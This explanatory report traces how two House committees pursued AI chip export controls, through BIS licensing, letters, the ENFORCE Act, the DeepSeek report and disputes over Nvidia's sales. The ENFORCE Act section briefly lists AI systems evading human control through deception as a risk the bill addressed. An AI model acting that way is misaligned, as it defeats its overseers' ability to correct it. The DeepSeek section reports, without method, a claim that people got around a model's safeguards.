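# How the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China Work Together on AI Chip Export Controls

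## What each committee can do about chip exports

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (HFAC) and the House Select Committee on China lead the US House of Representatives' efforts to keep advanced AI chips from China. Developers need thousands of these chips to train and run the strongest AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell the most powerful ones to Chinese buyers. Such rules, called export controls, forbid sending a product or technology abroad, or to a given buyer, without the government's permission. HFAC is an old, permanent committee that writes the law on export controls. The House created the Select Committee, whose official title refers to "strategic competition" with the Chinese Communist Party, in January 2023. The Select Committee can investigate and recommend but cannot send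 a bill to the House, and this difference explains much of what the two committees have done together.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), rather than either committee, decides who may buy a chip.

### How BIS licenses a sale

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell its H200 chip to a cloud company in Beijing. It has to check whether the H200 is on BIS's list of controlled items. The main test for AI chips is total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Under the rule BIS issued in October 2023, a chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and lower cut-offs apply to chips that pack their performance into a small area.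 Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under those limits, with a score just below 2,400. But BIS can also require a licence by writing to a seller directly, even for a chip under the limits, and it did so for the H20 in April 2025.

Nvidia files an application that names the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. BIS passes it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to give their views. Disagreements go through a series of interagency panels and can reach the president. BIS then grants the licence, with or without conditions, or refuses it. The outcome depends heavily on whether officials start from a "presumption of denial", which the seller has to overcome, or review the application case by case, with no presumed outcome. Anyone who wilfully ships a controlled chip without a licence risks up to 20 years in prison.

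BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In it, Congress left nearly all the detail to the executive branch, including the performance thresholds and the presumption for or against a sale. The act also exempts export controls from most court review and from the public comment procedure that most agencies must follow before issuing a rule. An administration can therefore tighten or loosen the chip rules quickly, and people who object have little recourse outside Congress.

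### Why a letter cannot bind BIS

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision. The Court held that Congress can change the legal duties of people outside the legislative branch only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A letter to BIS from one or two committee chairs is therefore only a request.

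Under ECRA, the Commerce Department must hand over licence applications and similar records, which are otherwise confidential, when the chair or senior minority member of a committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" asks for them. HFAC clearly qualifies. The Select Committee's claim is more debatable because it only has authority to investigate, but a letter from both chairs avoids the question.

Publicity can also get officials to act without a new law. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) credited the Select Committee's investigations with getting the Department of Homeland Security to step up inspections of small packages, which may contain goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang. But agencies can reverse such changes when the pressure eases.

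A committee can go further than a letter by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. A subpoena can help the committee find out why BIS approved a sale, but it cannot cancel the approval. If a witness defies it, the House has to vote to hold that person in contempt and then rely on the Justice Department or a court to enforce the subpoena. A statute, by contrast, could set a performance threshold, make BIS notify Congress before it approves certain sales, or order BIS to refuse them.

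### The two committees side by side

HFAC's claim to such a statute rests on House Rule X, which divides subjects among the standing committees. The *Rules of The House of Representatives of The United States* lists "export controls" under Foreign Affairs. HFAC's own *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) assigns ECRA and licensing policy for "dual-use" technology to the full committee rather than a subcommittee. Dual-use goods, which include AI chips, have both civilian and military uses.

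The House created the Select Committee on 10 January 2023 by a vote of 365 to 65, as The Wire China reported. Its founding resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), gives the committee "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution." The committee's sole authority was to investigate China's economic, technological and security progress and its competition with the United States, and to recommend policy. Any legislative proposals it adopted had to go to the relevant standing committees within 30 days. For export controls, that committee is HFAC.

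The House renewed the Select Committee in January 2025 and changed its mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) describes the new task as recommending policies to counter the Chinese Communist Party's threats to the United States and its allies. The committee still has no legislative authority, but its other powers, including holding hearings and issuing subpoenas, are much like those of a standing committee. Its findings and proposals are due by 31 December 2026.

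| | HFAC | Select Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Standing committee under House Rule X | Separate resolutions in 2023 and 2025 |
| Receives export-control bills | Yes | No |
| Amends bills and reports them to the House | Yes | No |
| Holds hearings | Yes | Yes |
| Issues subpoenas | Chair, after consulting the ranking member, or the committee by majority vote | Chair |
| Adopts committee reports | By majority vote | By majority vote |
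| Duration | Permanent | Lapses with each Congress unless the House renews it |

The Select Committee has, if anything, more freedom to investigate than HFAC. HFAC's chair must consult the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, before issuing a subpoena. The *Rules of the Select Committee* delegate the subpoena power to the chair without that condition. They also let the chair decide, subject to appeal to the committee, whether a witness may rely on common-law privileges such as the confidentiality of talks between lawyer and client, which could matter a great deal to a company under investigation. The Select Committee's subject is also broad enough that it can follow a chip from the designer through a shell company to a Chinese military laboratory without asking at each step whether the matter belongs to foreign affairs, banking or defence.

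### From a bill to a law

Any House member can introduce a bill. The Speaker then refers it to committee under Rule X, which is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. An export-control bill goes to HFAC, and the Speaker can also refer it to another committee if it touches that committee's subject.

HFAC's chair decides whether the bill gets a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. Most bills in Congress never get one. The chair normally announces a markup at least a week ahead, and members receive the agenda 48 hours before it. A third of the members is enough for most business, but a majority, or 26 members when all 51 seats are filled, must be present to send a bill to the full House. Members may not vote by proxy.

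A reported bill then needs time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders control. They can bring it up under a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority to pass the bill. Otherwise the Rules Committee sets the terms and a simple majority is enough. If a chair or the leadership is holding back a bill, members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, though these petitions seldom succeed.

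In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls, rather than HFAC's usual counterpart, the Foreign Relations Committee. Most contested bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Both houses must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The possibility of a veto is especially important for chip bills, because a bill that limits BIS's discretion limits the president's own administration. Bills that have not completed this process when a two-year Congress ends expire. The ENFORCE Act, an early bill on AI exports, expired this way after HFAC approved it in May 2024.

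Members can get around some of these obstacles by attaching export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy. Congress has passed the NDAA every year for more than six decades, and members try to attach other measures to it because leaders of both parties expect it to pass. They can do this through amendments in committee or on the floor, or during the final negotiations between the two houses. A president can stop an attached provision only by vetoing the whole bill. ECRA became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. The Armed Services committees manage the bill, but by custom they seek the consent of the committee with jurisdiction over an outside provision, so HFAC's chair can help an export-control measure into the NDAA or help keep it out. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's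 Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, called for export-control legislation in the year-end defence bill.

### Members and leaders

Despite the limits on the Select Committee, its members can sponsor or cosponsor bills, offer amendments and vote on the floor like any other representative. In August 2026, for example, the Select Committee Democrats announced that Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Dan Newhouse, a Republican member of the committee, had reintroduced the CCP Fentanyl Sanctions Act alongside the committee's two leaders. All four acted as individual legislators. A "Select Committee bill" in a press release can only be a bill that members introduced in this way.

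These members cannot vote in an HFAC markup unless they also belong to HFAC. An outside member may take part in an HFAC hearing only if every HFAC member present consents, and only after HFAC's own members have had their turn. Three people appear on both the Clerk of the House's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States* roster and LegiList's *Foreign Affairs Committee* roster: Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Young Kim of California, and Democrat Greg Stanton of Arizona. They can bring findings from one committee to the other and vote on the resulting bill. But three votes out of 51 will rarely decide a markup, and neither of the Select Committee's leaders sits on HFAC. To get a bill reported, Moolenaar has to persuade HFAC's chair.

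Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, chaired HFAC in 2023 and 2024, and Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, has chaired it since January 2025. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, has been ranking member throughout. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, was the Select Committee's first chairman. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, took over when Gallagher left Congress in April 2024, and Speaker Johnson's office (2025) confirmed that he would stay on for the next Congress. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the committee's senior Democrat until he stepped down in January 2026 (Select Committee Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi to Step Down as Ranking Member of House Select Committee*, 2026). Ro Khanna of California succeeded him.

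Moolenaar, Mast, Meeks and Khanna hold these posts in early December 2026, but that will soon change. Democrats won the House in November, and the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Boggs (2026), in *Hakeem Jeffries poised to become first Black speaker of the House*. Republicans will then lose both chairs. The Jewish Press' *Likely Chair of House Foreign Affairs if Democrats Gain Control Pro-Israel* (2026) named Meeks as the probable next head of HFAC. The Select Committee will lapse unless the new majority votes to renew it, and Meeks is among the members trying to bring its work under HFAC, as Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026) reported from Taiwan.

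## Early joint letters, the ENFORCE Act and the DeepSeek report, 2023 to April 2025

At first, the two committees worked together on chips mostly by sending letters, which chairs can do without a vote. In August 2023, Gallagher and McCaul wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about export controls, shortly before she travelled to Beijing. During her visit, the Chinese electronics company Huawei unveiled a phone that gave the two chairs a much stronger complaint against BIS.

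### Huawei's phone and the letters of 2023

The phone, the Mate 60 Pro, ran on a processor from SMIC, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker. SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process, which US equipment controls had aimed to keep from China. A factory with that process can make AI chips as well as phone chips. McCaul later wrote that an SMIC plant was producing a graphics processor too powerful for an American company to export to China, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

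On 14 September McCaul, Gallagher and eight other House Republicans wrote to Alan Estevez, the head of BIS. Mast, then chairman of an HFAC subcommittee, also signed. They made seven demands in their letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They wanted BIS to revoke every licence to supply Huawei or SMIC, refuse new ones, and add all of both companies' subsidiaries to the Entity List, its register of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods. They also wanted an import ban on SMIC's chips, criminal charges against executives of both companies, and sanctions to cut both companies off from the US financial system. BIS could not have done all of this alone, because the Justice Department brings criminal charges and the Treasury normally runs financial sanctions.

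The administration made few commitments. The Commerce Department had already said it was looking into the chip and had called export controls "just one tool" for dealing with China, according to Al Jazeera's *US Republicans demand full sanctions, charges against China’s Huawei, SMIC*.

Three weeks later McCaul and Gallagher took their complaints about BIS to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In a letter published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023), they repeated the call for sanctions and asked for BIS to finish revising its October 2022 chip rules. They also wanted BIS to require a licence for cloud computing services, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. They accused BIS of ignoring its own deadline for penalising companies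 that it could not inspect. The White House and BIS did not respond to requests for comment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Swift Update to China Chip Controls* (2023).

BIS issued its tighter chip rule on 17 October, eleven days after the letter. The letter probably did not cause the rule, because the chairmen were asking BIS to finish a revision already under way, and eleven days is very little time to write such a complex rule. The rule also did not extend licensing to cloud computing, and the Select Committee was still asking for controls on remote access in April 2025.

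The other demands were no more successful at first. In March 2024 Estevez told HFAC that SMIC had "potentially" broken US rules, but he would not say whether BIS was investigating, according to Export Compliance Daily. In May BIS revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, partly meeting the demands in the September letter. The Biden administration never imposed the financial sanctions.

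### The ENFORCE Act

At an HFAC markup on 22 May 2024, McCaul praised the Intel and Qualcomm decision and asked members to approve the ENFORCE Act, H.R. 8315. BIS could already stop exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, but the committee argued in its summary of the bill that BIS had no clear authority over the AI systems that run on those chips. An American company could therefore sell its most powerful model to a Chinese buyer without applying for a licence. The bill addressed that gap without changing the chip rules.

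McCaul had introduced the bill on 8 May with both leaders of the Select Committee, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, and with Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat on HFAC. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) also lists Meeks and Mast as cosponsors. The leaders of both parties on both committees therefore supported the bill, as did Mast, HFAC's next chairman.

The text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024). It defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any software or hardware implementation of AI, including model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. A system was "covered" if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so. The bill gave three examples:

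- making it much easier to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically across many targets
- evading human control through deception

A system with such abilities would still be covered if safeguards stopped ordinary users from reaching them. The definition also covered systems that could reasonably be expected to have these abilities, for example because they resembled models in which the abilities had appeared unexpectedly. This definition was provisional, and Commerce would have had a year to write its own in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It could then have updated that definition as needed.

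The bill let the president require Americans, wherever they were, to get a Commerce licence before exporting a covered system. The president could also require a licence for "other activities" that might support a system's development, use or maintenance, which could have included an American researcher's work in a Chinese laboratory. The same powers applied to emerging technologies that the government had identified as essential to national security. But the bill did not oblige the president or BIS to control any particular model.

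The bill's last section would have amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. That law exempts information and informational materials, unless export-control law already restricts them. The exemption still referred to the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the bill replaced that reference with one to ECRA, the law's successor. HFAC described this as an update, but it could have affected the control of model weights. A developer might argue that weights, which are files of numbers, count as information. Under the new wording, that argument would have failed for any weights that BIS controlled.

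Software companies opposed the bill outright. The Software & Information Industry Association's *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024) warned that licensing would delay American releases and help foreign competitors. It also argued that licences would not suit AI models because the models change constantly. This argument is weak because developers usually release a model as a fixed version, which a licence could name. The association's stronger point was that nobody had yet agreed how to measure the risks on which the bill's definition depended.

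Civil-liberties groups were more worried about open publication. Posting a model online counts as an export because it makes the model available abroad. Existing rules exempt published software, but only if its publisher places no restrictions on sharing it, and many "open" models come with limits on their use. In a letter (ACLU, 2024), the American Civil Liberties Union and three other groups warned that the bill could let Commerce effectively ban such publication, which might violate the First Amendment. They pointed out that the weapons, cyber and human-control harms were only examples, so the definition had no firm boundary. They proposed telling BIS to make sure the exemption covered open AI systems, rather than asking HFAC to drop the bill.

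McCaul said at the markup that the bill would allow controls on closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models". The bill as introduced had no exemption for open models. HFAC amended it that day and approved it 43 to 3 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024).

The bill expired in January 2025 without a vote in the full House. PolicySoup's *H.R. 4831 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2025) lists an August 2025 bill with the same short name, but that bill is an unrelated child-safety measure. It is unclear whether anyone reintroduced the AI bill under another name.

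### The G42 deal and the "clear redlines" letter

While the ENFORCE Act waited for a floor vote, the two committees took up Microsoft's $1.5 billion partnership with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The deal, announced in April 2024, involved both chips and models. The Select Committee had already raised G42 that January, when Gallagher wrote to Raimondo about the company's links to China, including those of its chief executive, Peng Xiao.

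Moolenaar and McCaul built on that work in a letter to Sullivan on 10 July, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published. They accepted that Microsoft would restrict sensitive technology in the deal's first phase. The second phase worried them more because it would send restricted chips and model weights to the UAE, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. They asked to see an official intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military before any technology moved. They also asked officials to brief both committees before approving the second phase, and called for a general framework to decide which countries could have American chips and models.

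Axios reported that by the start of January 2025 the government had approved exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE under the deal. Whatever assurances the committees received, their letter did not stop the exports, and Moolenaar still had "serious concerns" about the deal.

The Biden administration was also about to issue the kind of framework they had called for, an "AI diffusion" rule that would require licences worldwide for advanced chips and the weights of powerful closed models. On 2 January Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi urged Raimondo to go ahead with it and to set "clear redlines" for countries that wanted American technology. In their letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), they proposed denying advanced American chips to any country that hosted a Chinese military base and restricting access to closed model weights for any country that hosted Huawei's cloud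 infrastructure. HFAC's leaders did not sign, although McCaul was still chairman for one more day.

Raimondo and Sullivan presented the framework on 13 January, a week before President Trump took office. It was nearly complete when the letter arrived, so the letter probably endorsed the framework rather than prompting it. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) reports that about two dozen close allies were exempt from the framework's limits, but others, including Poland and Estonia, were not. Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American competitiveness, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee had warned against "draconian restrictions". The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the framework.

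The framework also weakened the case for the ENFORCE Act. HFAC had argued that BIS lacked clear authority over AI systems, but BIS was now claiming that existing law let it require licenses for exporting model weights. The framework was rescinded before a court could rule on that claim.

### What the Select Committee found about DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that rivalled leading American systems and had apparently cost far less to develop. Nine days later Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Michael Waltz, Trump's national security adviser, again without the signature of any HFAC leader. They asked him to consider export controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence (House Select Committee on China, 2025). They also wanted stricter licensing for countries such as Singapore, through which they suspected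 chips were reaching China.

The House Select Committee on China published its own report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April. The committee made four main accusations and had gathered much more evidence for some than for others.

| Accusation | Evidence the committee gathered | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends Americans' data to China | Little beyond a reading of DeepSeek's privacy policy | Security firms' tests and press reports |
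| The chatbot censors political answers | None | A testing company's results and press reports |
| DeepSeek copied American models | A letter from OpenAI and meetings with US companies | OpenAI's published terms of use |
| DeepSeek uses restricted Nvidia chips | A chart drawn from Nvidia's financial filings | An analyst firm's estimate and press reports on smuggling |

The committee also used Chinese corporate filings to show how DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled the company and was linked to the hedge fund that financed it.

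DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it stores user data in China, where the authorities can compel companies to hand it over. Researchers at Feroot Security also found code in DeepSeek's login page linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. This evidence shows only that spying was possible. The committee acknowledged that the extent of any transmission was "unconfirmed", but still concluded that DeepSeek was a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering.

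On censorship, the House Select Committee on China cited a test by Promptfoo, a company that checks AI models for flaws. Promptfoo reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics 85% of the time. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), gave the figure as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", as though it applied to every question.

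The committee's strongest original evidence concerned distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and used those models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI could see activity on its own accounts that outsiders could not, but it was also DeepSeek's competitor. The committee's summary called the distillation "unlawful", but its detailed finding was that DeepSeek had broken American companies' terms of service, which is not necessarily a crime. Copying also would not explain everything DeepSeek had achieved. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which credited the company with "genuine technological breakthroughs of its own".

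### The 60,000 chips

The report's best-known number, at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, was an estimate by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. The committee did not count the chips or trace their purchase. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek probably had access to 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100.

Even if the estimate is right, most of those chips could have reached China legally. Nvidia needed no licence to sell the H20 there until April 2025. It could also sell the A100 freely until the 2022 controls and the H800 until the October 2023 controls. The H100s, a sixth of the total, are much harder to explain without smuggling or some other breach, because the 2022 controls covered them almost from the start of sales. The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used "tens of thousands" of chips that were "currently restricted", which doesn't establish whether they were restricted when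 DeepSeek got them.

The evidence for some of the legal purchases is firmer. DeepSeek's researchers had described a cluster of 10,000 A100s in a paper that the committee cited. CSIS's *DeepSeek* noted that they had also reported training V3, the model that preceded R1, on H800s.

The committee pointed to Singapore as evidence of smuggling. Nvidia's filings attributed a large and growing share of its revenue to customers there, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of the total. This gap shows that Singapore-based buyers had most of their chips delivered elsewhere, but not that the chips went to China. The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports to DeepSeek. The Reuters headline in the committee's footnote made a weaker claim, describing fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips.

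The press release accused Nvidia of "corporate complicity" because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had ordered a chip designed around the controls, although a chip that stays below the legal limit complies with them.

### The recommendations and Nvidia's reply

Most of the committee's recommendations would have tightened export controls. It wanted more money for BIS, controls on the H20 and on chipmaking equipment, and limits on remote access to American chips. It also wanted to require exporters to add location verification to chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion. The committee also suggested that manufacturers report who ultimately used their products, and that the federal government stop buying Chinese AI models.

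BIS could have carried out some of these proposals by rule. Others, including a programme to pay whistleblowers who reported export violations, needed a bill from HFAC or another standing committee. The advocacy group ARI noted that a later chip-smuggling bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, included such a programme.

On the day the report was released, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia. They asked for its communications with DeepSeek, any contracts with Chinese organisations under US restrictions, and a list of customers in China and certain other Asian countries that had bought its AI chips. They gave the company until 30 April to answer, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*.

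Nvidia first replied publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" on what it could sell and where. In the statement Huot-Marchand quoted, the company also stressed the jobs and tax revenue it created. It later gave the committee internal records, which Moolenaar used in a January 2026 letter about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek.

### Whether the report led to the H20 restriction

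In July 2025, as Nvidia prepared to resume H20 sales, the Select Committee claimed some credit for the earlier restriction. In *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), it wrote that the ban "closely followed the release of the Committee's report".

BIS extended controls to the H20 before the committee recommended doing so. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to investors dated 15 April, states that the government told the company on 9 April that H20 exports to China would need a licence. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The committee's report, which included the recommendation, came out on 16 April.

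In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Moolenaar also overstated the report's findings, saying it had "detailed" how H20s "directly enabled" R1 (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The report gave SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many H20s DeepSeek had, but offered no evidence of their role in developing R1.

The January letter to Waltz is more likely to have influenced the decision, since the Select Committee's leaders had asked for an H20 control ten weeks before Nvidia heard of one. Officials could also have seen the report's findings before publication, though Moolenaar did not say so in July. But the government gave Nvidia a different reason from the one in the letter, where Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had stressed DeepSeek's use of the H20 and the need to control chips used for inference (running a trained model). Officials told Nvidia they were concerned that H20s might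 end up in a Chinese supercomputer. *The H20 Problem*, an Institute for Progress paper, argued for a restriction on the same grounds, but it came out only shortly before Nvidia's disclosure, when the government had already acted.

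## Disputes over Nvidia's sales and the bills they led to, July 2025 to October 2026

Three months after BIS restricted the H20, Nvidia announced that it would apply for licences to resume selling the chip to China. Moolenaar objected in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July 2025. No HFAC leader signed that letter or the three others about Nvidia that Moolenaar sent Lutnick by the end of January 2026.

Defenders of the sales had pointed out that the H20 was much weaker than Nvidia's best chips. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on China published, Moolenaar called this "the wrong comparison". He wanted officials to compare the H20 with what China could make in quantity. A US official estimated that Huawei could make only about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, and the H20 had better memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. Moolenaar also suggested that the Chinese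 company Tencent was using H20s in breach of a US rule on supercomputers, because about 4,550 of them would meet the legal definition of a supercomputer. He inferred the size of Tencent's cluster from a report that the company had trained a large model on H20s.

Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 8 August on how many H20s would go to China, who would buy them and what had changed since the ban. The administration began issuing licences that month anyway.

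### The rolling threshold

In a letter of 25 August, Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would let American companies sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the best ones it made at commercial scale (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The threshold would move with Chinese industry, whereas BIS's thresholds are fixed numbers, such as the processing score of 4,800. He also proposed holding China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's.

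BIS would judge each chip on its processing performance, its performance relative to its area, the speed of its connections to other chips and its memory bandwidth (how fast it can move data in and out of memory). US intelligence agencies would assess China's chips and production capacity every year, and BIS would reset the limits based on those assessments.

Suppose China's best mass-produced chip scores 100. Moolenaar did not define "marginal", but if it means 10%, Nvidia could sell China chips that score up to 110. Suppose also that the chips America installs that year have a combined score of 1 million. China's ceiling is a tenth of that, or 100,000. If Chinese factories make 400 of their best chips, they use up 40,000, which leaves room for 60,000 in imports, or 545 chips that score 110.

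The next year, China's best chip scores 150, so the limit for a single chip rises to 165. Chinese factories make 600 of their new chips, for a total of 90,000, while America's total grows to 1.2 million. China's ceiling is 120,000, which leaves 30,000 for imports. At that limit, China can buy 181 chips, which is far fewer than the year before, though each one can be better.

With real figures, the ceiling would have let China import many chips. Moolenaar estimated that American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips in 2025. If all chips were equal, China's share would have been 1.4 million. Subtracting Huawei's 200,000 would have left room for 1.2 million imports, six times Huawei's output. The letter also did not say whether chips already in China would count towards the ceiling.

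A fixed ban is easier to enforce and gives companies more certainty. But Chinese chips may eventually overtake the limit, and American companies would then lose sales without the ban denying China anything. The rolling threshold avoids this problem but depends on an accurate estimate of what China can make. If BIS overestimates the performance of Chinese chips, it will allow exports of American chips that are much better.

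Nvidia argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology, because Chinese developers who write software for its chips would find it costly to switch, whereas a ban sends their money to Huawei. Moolenaar accepted part of this argument, writing that direct sales could help maintain China's reliance on American hardware, but that even moderately better chips would help Chinese AI companies compete with American ones. Some security advocates rejected the compromise and called again for a strict ban, according to Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously* (2025). One critic doubted that the United States could create a lasting dependency that China was desperate to avoid.

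### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Moolenaar had also asked Lutnick to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. On 31 October he and Krishnamoorthi announced a bill to do this, the GAIN AI Act. Companies seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to China would have had to certify that American customers came first, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill aims to protect America's leadership in AI chips*. The bill did not ban sales outright, but it could have blocked many sales while chips were scarce.

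Nvidia opposed the idea. Negotiators removed such a provision from the fiscal year 2026 NDAA despite support from both parties, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. White House officials had reportedly concluded that a Huawei system, the CloudMatrix 384, performed as well as an Nvidia system built from Blackwell chips. Moolenaar disputed this in a letter of 12 December, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). He pointed out that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to match the Nvidia system. The analysis firm TechInsights had also found that key parts of Huawei's chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, so the system was poor evidence of what Chinese factories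 could do. He asked Lutnick to provide the analysis behind the decision by 15 January, but did not ask him to reverse the decision.

This disagreement exposed a problem with Moolenaar's own rolling threshold, which might have allowed the H200 if BIS had shared the White House's view of Huawei.

BIS issued its H200 rule on 13 January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, capped the number of chips and required independent testing in the United States. Sellers also had to certify that the chips would not serve military purposes.

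### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

Moolenaar used that last condition to attack the sales again on 28 January. He cited records that Nvidia had given the Select Committee after the DeepSeek report. They showed that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently by designing the algorithms, software and use of the hardware together. In an internal report, Nvidia boasted that DeepSeek's V3 model had needed only 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips, a figure DeepSeek had already published. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model for its own business customers.

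The records did not show that Nvidia knew of any military use. In the letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China acknowledged that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian company at the time and was not on any US blacklist. His evidence of military use came from other sources, mainly a Jamestown Foundation study of Chinese procurement records. He inferred that if Nvidia could not foresee this use, it could not reliably promise that H200 buyers had no military links.

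That is a reasonable doubt about the certificates, but DeepSeek's case supports it less than Moolenaar suggested. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a Chinese military hospital could run one without any relationship with DeepSeek or access to its Nvidia chips.

Moolenaar described the H800s as "export-controlled" without saying when DeepSeek got them. DeepSeek may well have bought them legally, before the October 2023 controls. Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by providing technical help. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already told CNN in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chip technology.

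Moolenaar asked Commerce for stricter guidance on military users and a briefing by 13 February. He wanted the department to enforce the rule rigorously, even if this stopped all H200 exports to China.

### Chipmaking equipment

The two committees worked together more closely on the machines that China needs to make its own chips. The Select Committee spent 11 months gathering information from the five leading toolmakers, which are based in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that the companies had sold China $38 billion of products and services in 2024. This was 39% of their combined revenue and 66% more than China had spent in 2022.

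Much of this trade was legal because many controls covered only named Chinese companies. A toolmaker barred from selling a machine to a restricted factory could sell the same machine to another factory in China. US officials then had little chance of checking where it went. The committee therefore recommended controls on all of China, preferably in agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

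The committee also found that BIS had often approved sales to SMIC. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or a restricted affiliate, and BIS approved 110 and denied 22. The committee did not know which machines these licences covered, but acknowledged that they were probably not the most advanced. It did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

HFAC held its own hearing on equipment, and leaders of both committees then wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2026) contains the letter, dated 9 February, although India Weekly dated it 10 February. Mast, Meeks and Moolenaar signed it with five other members, including Greg Stanton, who sits on both committees. They cited the Select Committee's report and HFAC's hearing as evidence.

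The signatories asked the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on all equipment and components that China could not make itself, and to set deadlines. They said the United States should be ready to act alone if allies missed those deadlines, such as by banning American components from machines bound for China. They also wanted limits on servicing, because restricted factories already had many machines that needed regular maintenance. They requested a briefing within a month.

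### The MATCH Act and the order of events

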